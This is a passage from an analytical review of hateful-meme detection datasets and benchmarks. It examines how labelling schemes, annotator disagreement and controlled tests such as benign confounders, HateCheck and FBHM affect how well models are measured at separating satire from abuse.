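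Later researchers have changed what HarMeme's labels mean. *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge* follows most earlier work in merging "very harmful" and "partially harmful" into one class. Of the 1,249 memes in the merged class, 1,036 (83 per cent) were labelled only partially harmful. *MemeTAG* (2026) describes the two resulting classes as "hateful" and "non-hateful", and Shah and colleagues also call HarMeme a collection of hateful memes.

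Pramanick and colleagues stated that many harmful memes are not hateful. Yet a joke about a president who refuses to wear a mask could first be labeled "partially harmful" and later be counted as "hateful" in other researchers' results. If a detector did not flag the joke, those researchers would record a false negative for hate.

### Satire as the alternative to hate

*Hate Me Not* (Rajput, Rai and colleagues, 2022) made annotators choose between satire and hate. Its memes are about Indian politics and are in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Latin letters. Three annotators sorted 1,218 of them into 427 hate-inducing, 452 satirical and 339 non-offensive memes. In one satirical example, someone denies watching Pogo, a children's television channel, and threatens to complain to their mother.

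A meme counted as hate-inducing only if it contained at least one of the following: a sexist or racial barb that maligned a minority, "object stereotyping", or a hateful hashtag. The researchers told annotators not to choose this label because of any particular word, however offensive, which keeps satire from being labeled hate-inducing just for quoting a slur. But the stereotyping criterion has no exception for memes that repeat a stereotype to mock it. An annotator who applied it literally could label the Gary meme hate-inducing.

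Exclusive classes also leave no label for work that is both satirical and hateful, such as the antisemitic cartoons in *Die Brennessel*. *AHA-Memes* similarly allows the label "sarcasm" only for memes that are not hateful. A model trained on such labels learns to treat signs of irony as evidence against hate. A model trained on Memotion would learn nearly the opposite, because sarcastic memes in that dataset are about three times as likely to be offensive as the others. Both associations come from how the researchers set up the labels as well as from the memes.

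Rajput and colleagues mention "disguised hate", memes that might seem satirical to annotators but stir up hatred, among the reasons for their detector's errors. They expect their model to misclassify such memes. But if most of the annotators took a meme of this kind for satire, its official label is "satirical", and a model that correctly classified it as something else would be marked wrong. The error would then be in the label, and a better model could score worse.

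### Tone and content

Herrmann and colleagues have no label for satire, but much of it could fit one of their categories. They took 2,030 memes from Hateful Memes, about a fifth of the dataset, and replaced its single question with two, one about incivility and one about intolerance. They define incivility as a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone, and intolerance as content that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice, calls for segregation, violent speech, or stereotyping meant to disqualify other people. Annotators also chose subtypes, which for incivility are vulgarity, attacks on people, and aspersions against groups or institutions. The nine subtypes of intolerance include racism, religious intolerance and ableism.

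Half of the memes were civil and tolerant, and 31 per cent were uncivil and intolerant. Another 13 per cent were uncivil but tolerant, which is where the railing meme seems to belong. The remaining 6 per cent were civil but intolerant, as a courteous notice suggesting that Muslims would be happier in another country would be. A detector that relied on rudeness would flag the railing meme but not the notice.

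The definition refers to the purpose of a stereotype, so it can exempt a satirist who repeats one to ridicule it, provided annotators recognise that purpose. Some satire could also count as political intolerance, a subtype that includes delegitimising opposing political views. The subtype's description makes no exception for neo-Nazi views, so a strict annotator might still call the railing meme intolerant.

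The original Hateful Memes labels follow content more closely than tone. Treating every intolerant meme as hateful reproduces 89 per cent of the labels, while treating every uncivil meme as hateful reproduces 80 per cent. Political intolerance is the main exception. Only 35 per cent of the 63 politically intolerant memes are labelled hateful, the same proportion as across all 2,030 memes, compared with more than 90 per cent of the memes that annotators identified as racist.

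Herrmann and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on each set of labels and compared the balance of their errors:

| Model | Training and test label | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Hateful | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Intolerant | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hateful | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Intolerant | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The gap between the two error rates fell from 0.74 to 0.42 for LLaVA and from 0.54 to 0.28 for Qwen. Both models missed a smaller share of the memes they were meant to catch and raised more false alarms.

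Missing 52 per cent of intolerant memes is not directly comparable with missing 75 per cent of hateful ones, because the test labels changed along with the training labels and the two categories do not contain all the same memes. The lower figure therefore does not by itself show that the models excuse less abuse. A fairer comparison tests both versions of a model on the original hateful labels. LLaVA's accuracy was 73 per cent whichever labels it had trained on. Its weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each class, weighted by class size, rose from 0.67 to 0.71 with the new labels, suggesting somewhat better-balanced errors. Qwen's accuracy fell from 77 to 75 per cent and its weighted F1 barely changed.

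Training on the old and new labels together worked better, raising accuracy on the hateful labels to 76 per cent for LLaVA and 82 per cent for Qwen. These figures need some caution too, because when the researchers repeated Qwen's training on the hateful labels from five random starting points, its validation accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The results also don't show how many of the extra false alarms were satire, the error that matters most for memes like the one with the railing.

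### The same meme under seven schemes

In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) gave annotators in five countries the United Nations' definition of hate speech and asked only whether each meme met it, with "I don't know" as a third option. The table applies this scheme and the others to the railing meme. Its labels are predictions from the written rules and ignore limits on subject matter, such as PrideMM's focus on LGBTQ+ issues.

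| Dataset | Likely label | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | Not hateful | An annotator takes it as an attack on white people in general |
| Memotion | Sarcastic, humorous and perhaps slightly offensive | The workers' own sense of what is offensive |
| HarMeme and Harm-P | Partially harmful | An annotator treats satire as an alternative to harm |
| Indian Political Memes | Satirical | An annotator reads "master race" as a racial barb |
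| PrideMM | Humorous, with the hate label uncertain | Whether ridiculing the marchers goes beyond strong disagreement |
| Hateful Memes, relabelled by Herrmann and colleagues | Uncivil but tolerant | An annotator counts mockery of neo-Nazis as political intolerance |
| The five-country set from Bui and colleagues | Not hate speech | Annotators don't recognise the phrase, or take it as sincere |

A detector that flagged this meme would probably be right on HarMeme and wrong on Hateful Memes. The choice of scheme would matter much less for the abusive sofa meme about taxes, which would probably count as hateful, offensive, harmful, hate-inducing or intolerant, depending on which labels were available. A false positive rate for satire therefore means little without the labelling rules behind it. Averaging results across these datasets would make matters worse, because the same decision would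 be scored as correct on one dataset and wrong on another.

### How far annotators agree

Annotators can disagree even when they follow the same rules. The table gives the kappas for the main labels, and those from early practice rounds where researchers report them.

| Dataset | Label | Practice round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | Level of harm | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Harm-P | Level of harm | 0.27 | 0.68 |
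| PrideMM | Hate | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| PrideMM | Humour | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Indian Political Memes | Hate-inducing, satirical or non-offensive | – | 0.78 |
| Hateful Memes, relabelled | Incivility, between two experts | – | 0.77 |
| Hateful Memes, relabelled | Intolerance, between two experts | – | 0.78 |

The agreement figures are only roughly comparable because some researchers compared annotators in pairs and others measured agreement across a whole group. The datasets also differ in how many labels they use and how hard those labels are to apply.

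The annotators for HarMeme and Harm-P were linguists and specialists in language technology who had studied the guidelines, but in the practice rounds they agreed only modestly better than chance. For Harm-P, the researchers asked them to discuss their disagreements and label the same memes again, and kappa rose from 0.27 to 0.71. Part of that rise may reflect annotators remembering what they had just agreed. But kappa was still 0.68 on the full dataset, so they had evidently learned a convention they could apply to other memes.

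That convention came partly from the group's discussion. A different group could read the same guidelines, have a different discussion and settle on another rule for satire, with an equally high kappa. High agreement shows that a group was consistent, but not that it drew the boundary in the right place or that all its members understood the jokes. Indian Political Memes has the highest kappa in the table, yet the annotators' colleagues still worried about hatred that passed for satire.

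PrideMM's final figures may also overstate agreement. The annotators practised on 50 images, then on 200, and labelled a last batch of 50 while discussing the guidelines until they reached a consensus. The final kappas appear to come from this last batch. Agreement could have been lower on the rest of the dataset, where the annotators didn't settle hard cases through discussion.

In the study of tone and content, the two experts agreed far more with each other than with the third annotator, a trained non-expert, whose kappas with them were between 0.37 and 0.42. The comparison favored the experts because, after a meeting to align interpretations, the researchers reopened the memes on which the two had disagreed. The final label was a majority vote of all three, so the non-expert could not change it when the experts agreed, which they did on about nine memes in ten. The labels therefore mostly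 reflect how two specialists understood rudeness and intolerance, while the people who see memes on a platform are more like the third annotator.

None of these kappas measures agreement on satire alone. PrideMM's humour kappa comes closest, but it covers every kind of joke and measures only agreement on whether the creator was trying to be funny. Two annotators could agree that the curry house poster is a joke and still disagree about whom it mocks.

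### Noise or a real difference of judgement

Some disagreement is noise from annotators misreading a caption, clicking the wrong button or losing concentration, and more votes per meme would help with that. But if annotators understand a meme differently or disagree about what counts as hateful, a majority vote selects the most common label without showing that the other annotators were wrong. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether disagreement depends on who the annotators are. Random slips should cause no more disagreement between Americans and Indians than between two mixed groups.

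Bui and colleagues chose 300 English memes on religion, nationality, ethnicity, LGBTQ+ topics and political issues, and translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. At least five native speakers from each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China labelled every meme in their own language, and the majority view became that country's label. American annotators classed 51 per cent of the memes as hate speech, and Chinese annotators 63 per cent.

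On average, the labels from any two countries matched for 74 per cent of the memes. Agreement was highest between the United States and Germany, at 78 per cent, and lowest between the United States and India, at 67 per cent.

For comparison, the researchers repeatedly drew two groups of five labels for each meme at random from all the countries. These mixed groups agreed on 79 per cent of memes on average. Overall agreement between countries was 2.7 standard deviations below that average, and agreement between the United States and India was about 6 below, so chance is a poor explanation for either result. For three pairs of countries, including the United States and Germany, agreement did not differ significantly from that of the mixed groups.

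Nationality matters, but it accounts for only part of the disagreement. Labels from different countries differed on 26 per cent of memes on average, and labels from groups that mixed nationalities still differed on 21 per cent. That 21 per cent isn't all noise, because annotators can have real differences both across countries and within them. Within each country, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was only between 0.39 and 0.47.

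The researchers also asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why annotators in the two countries had labelled particular memes differently. More than half of the explanations concerned sensitivity about minorities, or social norms and values. Another 31 per cent concerned history and politics, or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Language errors accounted for 5 per cent of the explanations and ambiguous annotation for 10 per cent.

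Bui and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement between the two countries is cultural. The explanations are weaker evidence for this than the comparison with mixed groups. Someone asked why Indians and Americans disagree about a meme is likely to give a cultural reason, even if the labels differed only because one annotator was careless. Bui and colleagues could have checked for this by also asking for explanations of disagreements between two random groups, without saying where the groups came from.

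One of the memes shows that a real difference between annotators can come from knowledge as much as values. Its caption is "just in time for new year in cologne", and only the German annotators classed it as hate speech. On New Year's Eve 2015, Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, which led to a bitter argument over refugees. Annotators elsewhere may not have known what the caption referred to, and might have agreed with the Germans if they had been told. Satire often depends on such local knowledge, as the meme of the leaking tent does.

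Other differences would probably remain after an explanation. Average agreement between countries was 78 per cent for memes about religion but 61 per cent for those on LGBTQ+ topics, where the United States and China agreed only 42 per cent of the time. The LGBTQ+ figures are rough, since that category covered a single topic, transgender people, and probably had about 20 memes. But they matter for PrideMM, whose annotators were Indian university students aged 20 to 25. Their high kappas show that they agreed with one another about LGBTQ+ memes, but not whether older Indians or Americans of their own age would have agreed with them.

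The choice of annotators can also change how good a model looks. Bui and colleagues tested five large vision-language models zero-shot on the memes. The best model's answers matched the American labels 76 per cent of the time on average and the Indian labels 63 per cent. In 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and form of input, the answers were closest to the American labels. Writing the prompts in another country's main language made little difference.

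This study can't show how much of the disagreement concerned irony. It had no label for satire, and the researchers removed captions that depended on wordplay because they are hard to translate. Researchers could test for noise more directly by having annotators label satirical memes twice, several weeks apart, and say each time who they thought the joke targeted. Careless annotators would often contradict themselves. Someone who twice said that the railing meme attacked all white people would have a stable reading of it, even if most others thought that reading was wrong.

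Real disagreement between countries also limits how well any detector can score on a platform that applies one rule worldwide. All five countries agreed on 44 per cent of the memes, four agreed on 30 per cent, and the remaining 26 per cent split three to two. A detector that gives each meme a single answer could therefore match a country's own labels at most about 84 per cent of the time on average, by always choosing the label most countries gave.

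## Tests built from near-identical memes

When annotators disagree about satire, a detector's score on a dataset reflects both its own mistakes and doubtful labels. Controlled tests reduce this problem. Researchers change only one element of a meme and check whether the detector's classification changes when it should. The two sofa memes could serve as such a test because they differ only in the second line. A detector that flags both or neither can't distinguish them at the threshold used, however well it does on other memes.

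Some changes to a meme should reverse the detector's verdict, as the second line does in that example. Others, such as replacing one insulted group with another, should not affect it. Either kind of change can show that a detector relies on the wrong feature.

### Harmless twins for hateful memes

Kiela and colleagues wanted a dataset that no detector could classify well from the words or the picture alone. They started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that weren't memes left 162,000. Annotators then discarded memes that weren't in English, showed material such as nudity or calls to violence, or contained slurs, which are hateful whatever the picture shows. For each remaining meme, they looked for a stock photograph that preserved the original meaning and rebuilt the meme around it.

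Other annotators rated the rebuilt memes. For each hateful one, the team tried to make "benign confounders", harmless memes that differ from it only in the picture or only in the words. They had to find the smallest replacement that would flip the label. In the skunk example, which stands in for real hate speech, one confounder keeps "love the way you smell today" and replaces the skunk with roses. Another keeps the skunk and changes the words to "skunks have a very particular smell". *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes a hateful meme from the dataset that puts a caption containing the word "blast" over a man in traditional dress, so that the word suggests an explosion. The same caption is harmless over a picture of friends dancing.

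A detector that uses only the words can't tell the skunk from the roses, and one that uses only the picture can't tell the two skunk memes apart. Confounders make up 40 per cent of the test set and four in five of its harmless memes. This explains why the first picture-only models reached 52 to 53 per cent accuracy, barely better than guessing.

A separate group of trained annotators matched the official labels 84.7 per cent of the time, against 69.5 per cent for the best of the first models. The human figure is below 100 per cent partly because the labels are judgements, and agreement among the annotators who rated the memes was only 0.68 on the kappa scale.

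Facebook also ran a public competition on a new test set of 2,000 memes. *Hateful Memes*, the results page of the organiser, DrivenData, reports that more than 3,000 people entered and the top five submissions reached 70 to 75 per cent accuracy. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier 69.5 per cent. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that 674 of the new memes were harmless confounders, chosen using an existing model, VisualBERT, to find cases it got wrong.

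The twins also created a weakness in the test. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Memes in the Wild*, note that the winning team exploited a statistical bias in the way the dataset was made. Such a bias could arise because, in a complete set of three, the hateful meme shares its caption with one meme and its picture with the other. A program that compared the test memes with each other could use this pattern to find the hateful meme without interpreting any of them.

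By September 2026, detectors were almost as accurate as the annotators. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Learn Before You Judge* that a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, reached 83.5 per cent accuracy after learning background knowledge about the training memes and then learning to classify them. The same model scored 63.4 per cent zero-shot. The trained version had seen thousands of labelled memes from the same dataset, so it may have learned patterns specific to that dataset as well as how to read memes in general.

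Overall accuracy can also hide the failure that near-identical memes are meant to expose. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2023) shows three sets, each with one hateful meme and its two confounders. One detector correctly gave every confounder a probability of 0.005 or less of being hateful, but it gave the hateful memes only 0.454, 0.385 and 0.038, so it classified them as not hateful too. Its accuracy was 67 per cent, although it missed every hateful meme. It would score zero if a set counted as correct only when the detector classified all three memes correctly.

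### Why a confounder is usually not satire

Kiela and colleagues say that either replacement turns the mean skunk meme into "just a statement". Both replacements remove the hostile idea, which satire about prejudice usually has to repeat.

An annotator could make a confounder for the abusive sofa meme by keeping the sleeping man and replacing the text with "Night-shift workers need their sleep." That flips the label, and a detector can label the new meme correctly because nothing in it is hostile. The Gary meme would also flip the label, but it keeps the sentence about foreigners, so a detector has to recognize that the meme mocks the sentence. The annotators' instructions did not require them to choose the harder version.

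Some confounders may be satirical anyway, but the dataset doesn't label them, so nobody can score detectors on them separately. Removing slurs at the start also excluded counterspeech that quotes a slur, such as the parent's photograph of the school wall. Herrmann and colleagues consider the dataset's single label appropriate for a technical benchmark that prioritises standardised evaluation over realism. A detector could match human accuracy on this benchmark and still be poor at recognising satire.

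A newer dataset, MemeCF, includes sarcasm. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, collected 9,895 memes from existing datasets, choosing ones whose label depends on a small detail. Each meme comes with a note on whether the detail is in the words, the picture or both. The memes form three separate tasks, on hate, harm and sarcasm. Sharma and Patil's own detector was 71 per cent accurate on hate and 79 per cent on sarcasm, compared with 69 and 64 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B used zero-shot. Answering "yes" to every meme would score 55 per cent on either task.

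These results suggest that detecting sarcasm and detecting hate are partly different skills. They don't show whether a detector can combine them, because each meme is labelled for only one task. A model could correctly classify both the leaking tent meme and a cruel joke about refugees as sarcastic, and still fail to identify which one to flag.

### A check on real memes

The rebuilt memes are cleaner than most of what people post. To test how much this matters, Kirk and colleagues collected 2,840 images from Pinterest. An automatic classifier labelled 23 per cent of them as text-only images or screenshots, compared with 4 per cent of the Facebook memes.

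They then ran detectors trained on Hateful Memes under three conditions: Facebook memes with the supplied text, Facebook memes with text extracted by OCR, and Pinterest memes with text extracted by OCR. The table gives the F1 score for the hateful class.

| Detector | Facebook, supplied text | Facebook, OCR text | Pinterest, OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (BERT) | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Late fusion | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
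| Classifier trained on CLIP's image features | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The text-only detector's entire drop in performance came from replacing the supplied text with OCR output. The late-fusion detector's performance dropped more when the memes changed. The CLIP classifier uses only the image, so OCR errors could not affect it, and it did no worse on the Pinterest memes. Kirk and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP had already learned from about 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

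All these scores are low. In the Pinterest sample, 37 per cent of the memes counted as hateful, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.54, higher than late fusion's and only slightly lower than the CLIP classifier's. F1 for one class rewards frequent flagging, so the weaker detectors may still have picked up some useful information, but none of the detectors was close to reliable enough for moderation.

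The Pinterest labels are also too rough to test how well detectors handle satire. Like those of Oriol Sabat and colleagues, they came from search terms, such as "sexist memes" for hateful and "wholesome" or "maths" for harmless. Satire about sexists could therefore be labelled hateful. Most memes about maths are nothing like abuse, so they don't test whether a detector can handle harmless memes that are hard to classify.

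More recent detectors also perform poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. Sharma and Patil trained four on PrideMM's hate labels and tested them on Hateful Memes, where accuracy ranged from 55 to 61 per cent. The two datasets differ in subject, style and labelling rules, and the test doesn't show which difference caused the low accuracy.

### Functional tests of written hate speech

A functional test is a set of examples that all test one ability. The method comes from software engineering, and Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied it to written hate speech in *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, asking among other things what moderation systems get wrong. One interviewee said that people who quote a hateful remark to call out its author "will get picked up by the system".

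The researchers wrote 29 tests containing 3,728 short English texts. Eighteen tests cover forms of hate, and eleven cover harmless text that resembles it. Many of the harmless texts differ from a hateful one by only a word or two, as "I love immigrants" does from "I hate immigrants". Two tests cover counterspeech, which may quote a hateful sentence in full to condemn it.

In these tests, Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, flagged 90 per cent of the hateful texts, but also 84 per cent of the counterspeech that quoted hate. SiftNinja, another commercial tool, flagged only 9 per cent of the hateful texts but 20 per cent of the counterspeech.

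These detectors date from 2020 and early 2021 and could not process images, but the results isolate an error that also matters for satire. Counterspeech should be easier to classify than satire, because its writers usually object openly to the words they repeat. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach, including the counterspeech tests, to ten languages.

Röttger and colleagues deliberately left out humour because they wanted only examples with a clear correct answer, and their interviewees and earlier research disagreed about when a joke is hateful. One interviewee called it "a value judgment thing". The five annotators per text agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93, partly because the researchers had avoided the kind of case in which satire and abuse are hardest to separate.

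### FBHM: 500 jokes in ten versions

*FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) extended functional testing to English-language memes and restored irony to the tests. Four researchers drew up about 800 candidate templates and chose 500. They made ten versions of each, 5,000 memes in all, by changing only the group mentioned: Muslims, Jews, Black people, white people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants or disabled people. Two experts independently labelled the 500 base memes as hateful or not, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.84.

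The templates cover 25 functions in five families. One family includes sarcasm and other cases where the apparent sentiment differs from the intended one. Another contains harmless contrasts and counterspeech. The remaining three cover types of image, disguised wording, and visual structures such as metaphors.

Changing the group should not change the label, so the ten versions test whether a detector treats groups consistently. They do not pair satire with abuse, so to see how a detector handles the boundary between the two, we have to compare its results on different templates. This comparison is less controlled than the one between the two sofa memes.

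Bhaskar and colleagues reserved 500 memes for adapting models and tested on the other 4,500, of which 3,000 are hateful. A program that flagged every test meme as hateful would have an accuracy of 66.7 per cent. Its F1 score for the hateful class would be 6,000 / (6,000 + 1,500), or 80 out of 100. Its F1 for the harmless class would be zero, because it would label no meme harmless, so its macro-F1, the average of the two scores, would be 40.0. A coin toss would be less accurate, at 50 per cent, but would have a higher macro-F1 of 48.6.

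A model's accuracy and macro-F1, together with the known numbers of hateful and harmless memes, are enough to calculate how many of each kind it flagged. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

| Detector | Macro-F1 on Hateful Memes | Macro-F1 on FBHM | Accuracy on FBHM | Share of hateful FBHM memes flagged | Share of harmless FBHM memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 50.2 | 58.4% | 74% | 73% |
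| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.0 | 52.4 | 56.6% | 65% | 60% |
| Qwen-3, fine-tuned on Hateful Memes | 74.1 | 45.5 | 54.8% | 72% | 80% |
| Qwen-3, no fine-tuning | 68.3 | 46.0 | 54.8% | 71% | 78% |
| Pixtral, no fine-tuning | 58.7 | 41.5 | 65.4% | 97% | 98% |
| Coin toss | 50.0 | 48.6 | 50.0% | 50% | 50% |
| Flag everything | 32.9 | 40.0 | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |

Pixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, has the highest accuracy of the five models on FBHM, at 65.4 per cent, and the lowest macro-F1. It behaved almost exactly like the program that flags everything, passing only about 34 of the 1,500 harmless memes. Its accuracy comes from the large share of hateful memes in the test.

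GPT-5-mini flagged fewer memes but was no better at telling hateful ones from harmless ones, flagging both at almost the same rate. Fine-tuning Qwen-3 on Hateful Memes raised its score on that dataset by almost six points but did not improve its score on FBHM. Both the original and fine-tuned versions of Qwen-3 flagged a larger share of the harmless memes than of the hateful ones.

The larger share of hateful memes in FBHM can't explain these falls. A detector that correctly classified 74 per cent of hateful memes and 74 per cent of non-hateful ones would still have a macro-F1 of about 72 on FBHM. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the models had learned shortcuts specific to the older datasets. The fine-tuned Qwen-3 is good evidence for this, because it did well on memes from the dataset it had trained on and failed on unfamiliar ones. The models without fine-tuning may instead have done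 worse because FBHM is harder, since its makers chose structures that they believed current models consistently mishandle.

The prompt may have added to the false alarms, because it defined "not-hateful" as "an attack which is not hateful and follows social norms". Counterspeech isn't an attack on a group, and satire often breaks social norms, so neither fits that definition well. The researchers used the same prompt for Hateful Memes, where the models did better, but that dataset contains many harmless memes with no hostile language.

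Bhaskar and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models of 2026, so their results can't show how well the best current systems handle these jokes.

### Errors on ironic memes

The researchers used software that groups similar memes into clusters to find patterns in the errors of GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and a version of Qwen-3 that received 32 labelled examples with each question. Some of the largest clusters involve disguised or distorted wording, which is mainly a reading problem. Others involve irony, and the models made both kinds of mistake.

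One pattern among the hateful memes that the models missed is "pseudo-positive sarcasm", in which caring language carries a dehumanising message. In one example, a doctor in a hospital blames a patient's illness on not abusing a group enough. Qwen-3 missed 21 memes in this cluster. It also missed 33 that use inverted rhetoric, including a template that starts with a statement that we must not be against a group, then adds that it's "opposite day". GPT-5-mini's largest cluster of missed memes contains 44 in which someone is praised for not being like people who are hostile to a group. The researchers class these as hate hidden behind a compliment.

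Under Sperber and Wilson's theory, both jokes echo a view and reject it. Satire about prejudice rejects a prejudiced opinion, while the "opposite day" meme rejects the norm against prejudice. Both say something the author doesn't endorse, so to tell them apart, a detector has to recognize the irony and identify which view the author is mocking. A model that took irony as a sign of harmless fun would excuse the abusive meme, and so would one that took the words literally.

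The models flagged harmless memes, including counterspeech with captions such as "when u hate" followed by a group's name. All three models made this error, in clusters of 20 to 24 memes. They also flagged "ironic affirmation", meaning neutral or ironic praise. Qwen-3 flagged 17 memes with the exclamation that a group "never disappoint", and GPT-5-mini had a cluster of 35 with a different template. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the combination of negative words and the name of a protected group.

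The same weakness appears across whole families of memes. With the 32 examples, the different versions of Qwen-3 correctly classified only 24 to 36 per cent of the harmless contrasts and counterspeech, and wrongly flagged the rest. Even after the researchers adjusted Qwen-3 with their own steering method, its accuracy on the family that includes sarcasm and inverted rhetoric peaked at about 68 per cent.

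The researchers tested whether single trigger words cause the false alarms by covering one part of a meme at a time and checking whether the best adjusted version of Qwen-3 changed its classification. For 31 of 50 harmless memes that the model had flagged, no single cover changed the result. For 27 of 50 hateful memes that it had missed, covering some of the text or some of the picture corrected the error. The false alarms therefore seem to depend on more than one word or object. This is only moderate evidence against trigger words, though, because several of these memes repeat the same phrase in two places, so one copy could remain visible when the other was covered.

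### How far the FBHM results extend

The cluster sizes are weak evidence of how common each error is. Since every template has ten versions, a cluster of 21 memes could come from as few as three templates. The 25 functions average only 20 templates each, so a model that misunderstood two or three of a function's templates would appear to have a serious problem with that kind of irony.

The same repetition makes the overall results less precise than they would be with 4,500 unrelated memes. If a model classifies all ten versions of a template the same way, the 1,500 harmless memes are effectively only 150 independent examples. The margin of error on GPT-5-mini's 73 per cent false positive rate would then be about seven percentage points either way, compared with two for 1,500 unrelated memes. Even at the low end of that range, the rate would be far too high for a usable moderator. But the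 gap between the fine-tuned Qwen-3's rates on hateful and harmless memes, 72 and 80 per cent, could be due to chance.

Making each joke work for ten groups also limits which jokes the benchmark can include. The sandwich meme's caption, "So who's making the sandwiches?", depends on a stereotype about women and loses its point if a man opens the board meeting. The researchers kept only templates they thought would work for all their intended groups, so abuse built on one group's particular history or stereotypes is probably underrepresented. Satire about that abuse would be missing for the same reason.

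Even for the jokes that remain, changing the group may alter the meaning. Readers may judge a line about white people differently from the same line about Black people. The kappa of 0.84 covers only the base memes, not all ten versions. One researcher later checked 200 labels, including a sample from the versions, and agreed with 188, called eight borderline and rejected four.

The checker rejected four of the 200 labels. One meme labelled as harmless counterspeech equated a mistake with disabled people being useless, and the checker thought it was hateful. The model had flagged it too, which counted as a false positive. The checker read two memes labelled as hateful as criticism of institutions that neglect a group's problems. In all three cases the dispute was over whom the meme attacked. Four rejections are too few to explain scores close to chance, but they show that experts can disagree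 about irony even in a benchmark they designed to have clear answers.

Four researchers made all the memes, in English and during a single period. They first spent a month studying current memes, but their jokes may still differ from those people post to amuse or harass others. The benchmark also contains far more hateful memes than an ordinary social media feed. The researchers say this reflects moderation queues, where software has already selected likely violations. The false positive rates apply to harmless memes that deliberately resemble abuse, and would be much too high as estimates for ordinary harmless posts, such as holiday photographs and jokes about cats.

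FBHM also has no function specifically for satire about prejudice. A more direct test would use many pairs like the sofa memes, with the same hostile sentence in both memes. It would count a pair as correct only if the detector flagged the abusive meme and passed the satirical one. Tossing a coin for each meme would get a quarter of the pairs right, and flagging everything would get none.

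## Model scores on jokes and memes collected online

Memes that people posted for one another are closer than FBHM's to what a detector will have to classify on a platform, but researchers who collect them can't control how an abusive joke differs from a harmless one. They also have to decide which memes count as abusive.

For *Harm or Humor* (2026), Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues hand-picked 3,000 written jokes, 6,005 images and 1,202 short videos, all meant as jokes. They left out plain hate slogans with no comic framing. A model that treats humour as a sign of harmlessness will therefore miss every harmful item in the collection.

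Seven volunteers independently labelled every item as safe or harmful, and the majority vote decided the label. They also divided the harmful jokes into explicit ones, where the harm is obvious (such as profanity or a graphic image), and implicit ones, where the reader has to infer it. Of the 3,701 English images, 2,286 are safe, 1,154 implicitly harmful and 261 explicitly harmful. The other 2,304 images are aimed at Arabic speakers.

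The researchers then asked models, zero-shot, whether each meme was harmful. On the English images, GPT-5.2 detected 88.5 per cent of the explicit harm but only 49.7 per cent of the implicit harm. Gemini 3 Pro detected 61.3 per cent of the explicit harm and 10.5 per cent of the implicit harm. Depending on how often the models flagged safe memes and what the volunteers counted as harmful, these figures may suggest that models miss much abuse because it looks like a joke.

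### The false alarms behind the scores

Sharshar and colleagues report recall because they consider a missed harmful joke the more serious failure. They give no false positive rates, but these follow from the figures they do give. GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 74.7 per cent on the English images, so the calculation runs as follows:

1. It classified 0.747 × 3,701 = 2,765 images correctly.
2. It caught 0.497 × 1,154 = 574 implicitly harmful images and 0.885 × 261 = 231 explicitly harmful ones, or 805 together.
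3. The remaining 2,765 − 805 = 1,960 correct answers must be safe images that it passed.
4. It therefore flagged 2,286 − 1,960 = 326 safe images, a false positive rate of 14 per cent.

These counts give a macro-F1 of 72.0, the same as the published score. The last two columns of the table come from the same calculation for each model.

| Model | Accuracy | Explicit harm caught | Implicit harm caught | All harm caught | Safe images flagged |
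|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 88.5% | 49.7% | 57% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 80.5% | 45.1% | 52% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 81.2% | 33.7% | 42% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.7% | 70.1% | 36.1% | 42% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.1% | 61.3% | 10.5% | 20% | 2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 61.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-NeXT called every image safe, so its accuracy is the share of safe images in the set. Gemini 3 Pro came fairly close to doing the same. GPT-5.2 caught about 523 more harmful images than Gemini 3 Pro but wrongly flagged about 279 more safe ones. A platform might be more willing to accept the extra false flags if it sends flagged memes to human reviewers than if it deletes them automatically.

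The first five models may separate harmful from safe images almost equally well and differ mainly in the threshold at which they flag a meme. Suppose each model has a hidden harmfulness score for every image, and the scores of harmful and safe images form two bell curves of equal width. The two rates in the last columns then determine the distance between the curves' centres. For all five models, this distance is between 1.18 and 1.24 standard deviations, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.80.

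The assumption can't be checked, because the models gave only labels and explanations. It also doesn't explain the whole gap on implicit harm. By the same calculation, if Gemini 3 Pro flagged safe images as often as GPT-5.2 did, it would catch about 39 per cent of the implicit harm, which is far more than 10.5 per cent but still less than GPT-5.2's 49.7 per cent.

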